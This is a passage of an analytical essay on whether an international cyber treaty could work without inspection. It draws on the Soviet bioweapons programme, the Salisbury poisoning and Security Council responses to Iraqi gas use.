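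The Soviet case is strong evidence that a purpose rule can't stop a determined government. It doesn't show that the rule caused the cheating, and Soviet leaders might well have built the same plants without a treaty. But the rule forced them to hide the work and lie about it, and it made the programme a violation, which Yeltsin later admitted. Secrecy also makes a programme harder to run, since a government can't openly recruit for it or sell its products, and any employee might defect and expose it, as Pasechnik did.

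False assurance is probably a smaller danger in cyber than in biology. A government might stop buying vaccines if it believed nobody had biological weapons. Hospitals and power companies would have to keep patching their computers under any treaty, because criminal gangs would still attack them. Intelligence services would be more likely to become complacent, particularly if ministers cut the budget for watching a rival state that had signed.

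The honest government's loss depends on what it gives up. If it destroyed all its exploits while a rival kept its own, it would lose a source of intelligence and a means of retaliation. If it promised only to leave hospitals and civilian power grids alone, it would lose much less, and a rival's violation would be easy to notice. It could still answer an attack with sanctions, arrests or operations against military targets.

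Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the best case for having a rule even without inspection. Governments disagree about which cyberattacks justify a response, so threats to punish them aren't very credible. She argues that drawing a clear line matters more than exactly where it goes. If a foreign agent cut the power to a city, the victim's allies could concentrate on who did it instead of arguing about whether it was forbidden. After the Salisbury poisoning, more than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats without waiting for an inspection or a trial.

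The Security Council's treatment of Iraq is a reason not to expect too much from this. Council members knew that gas was illegal and eventually said who was using it, but several still preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one. A cyber treaty could reduce the temptation to overlook a favored state's violations by committing members in advance to a minimum response, such as help for the victim and a public vote within 30 days of an investigators' report. Members could still vote to do nothing, but they would have to do so publicly after receiving the evidence.
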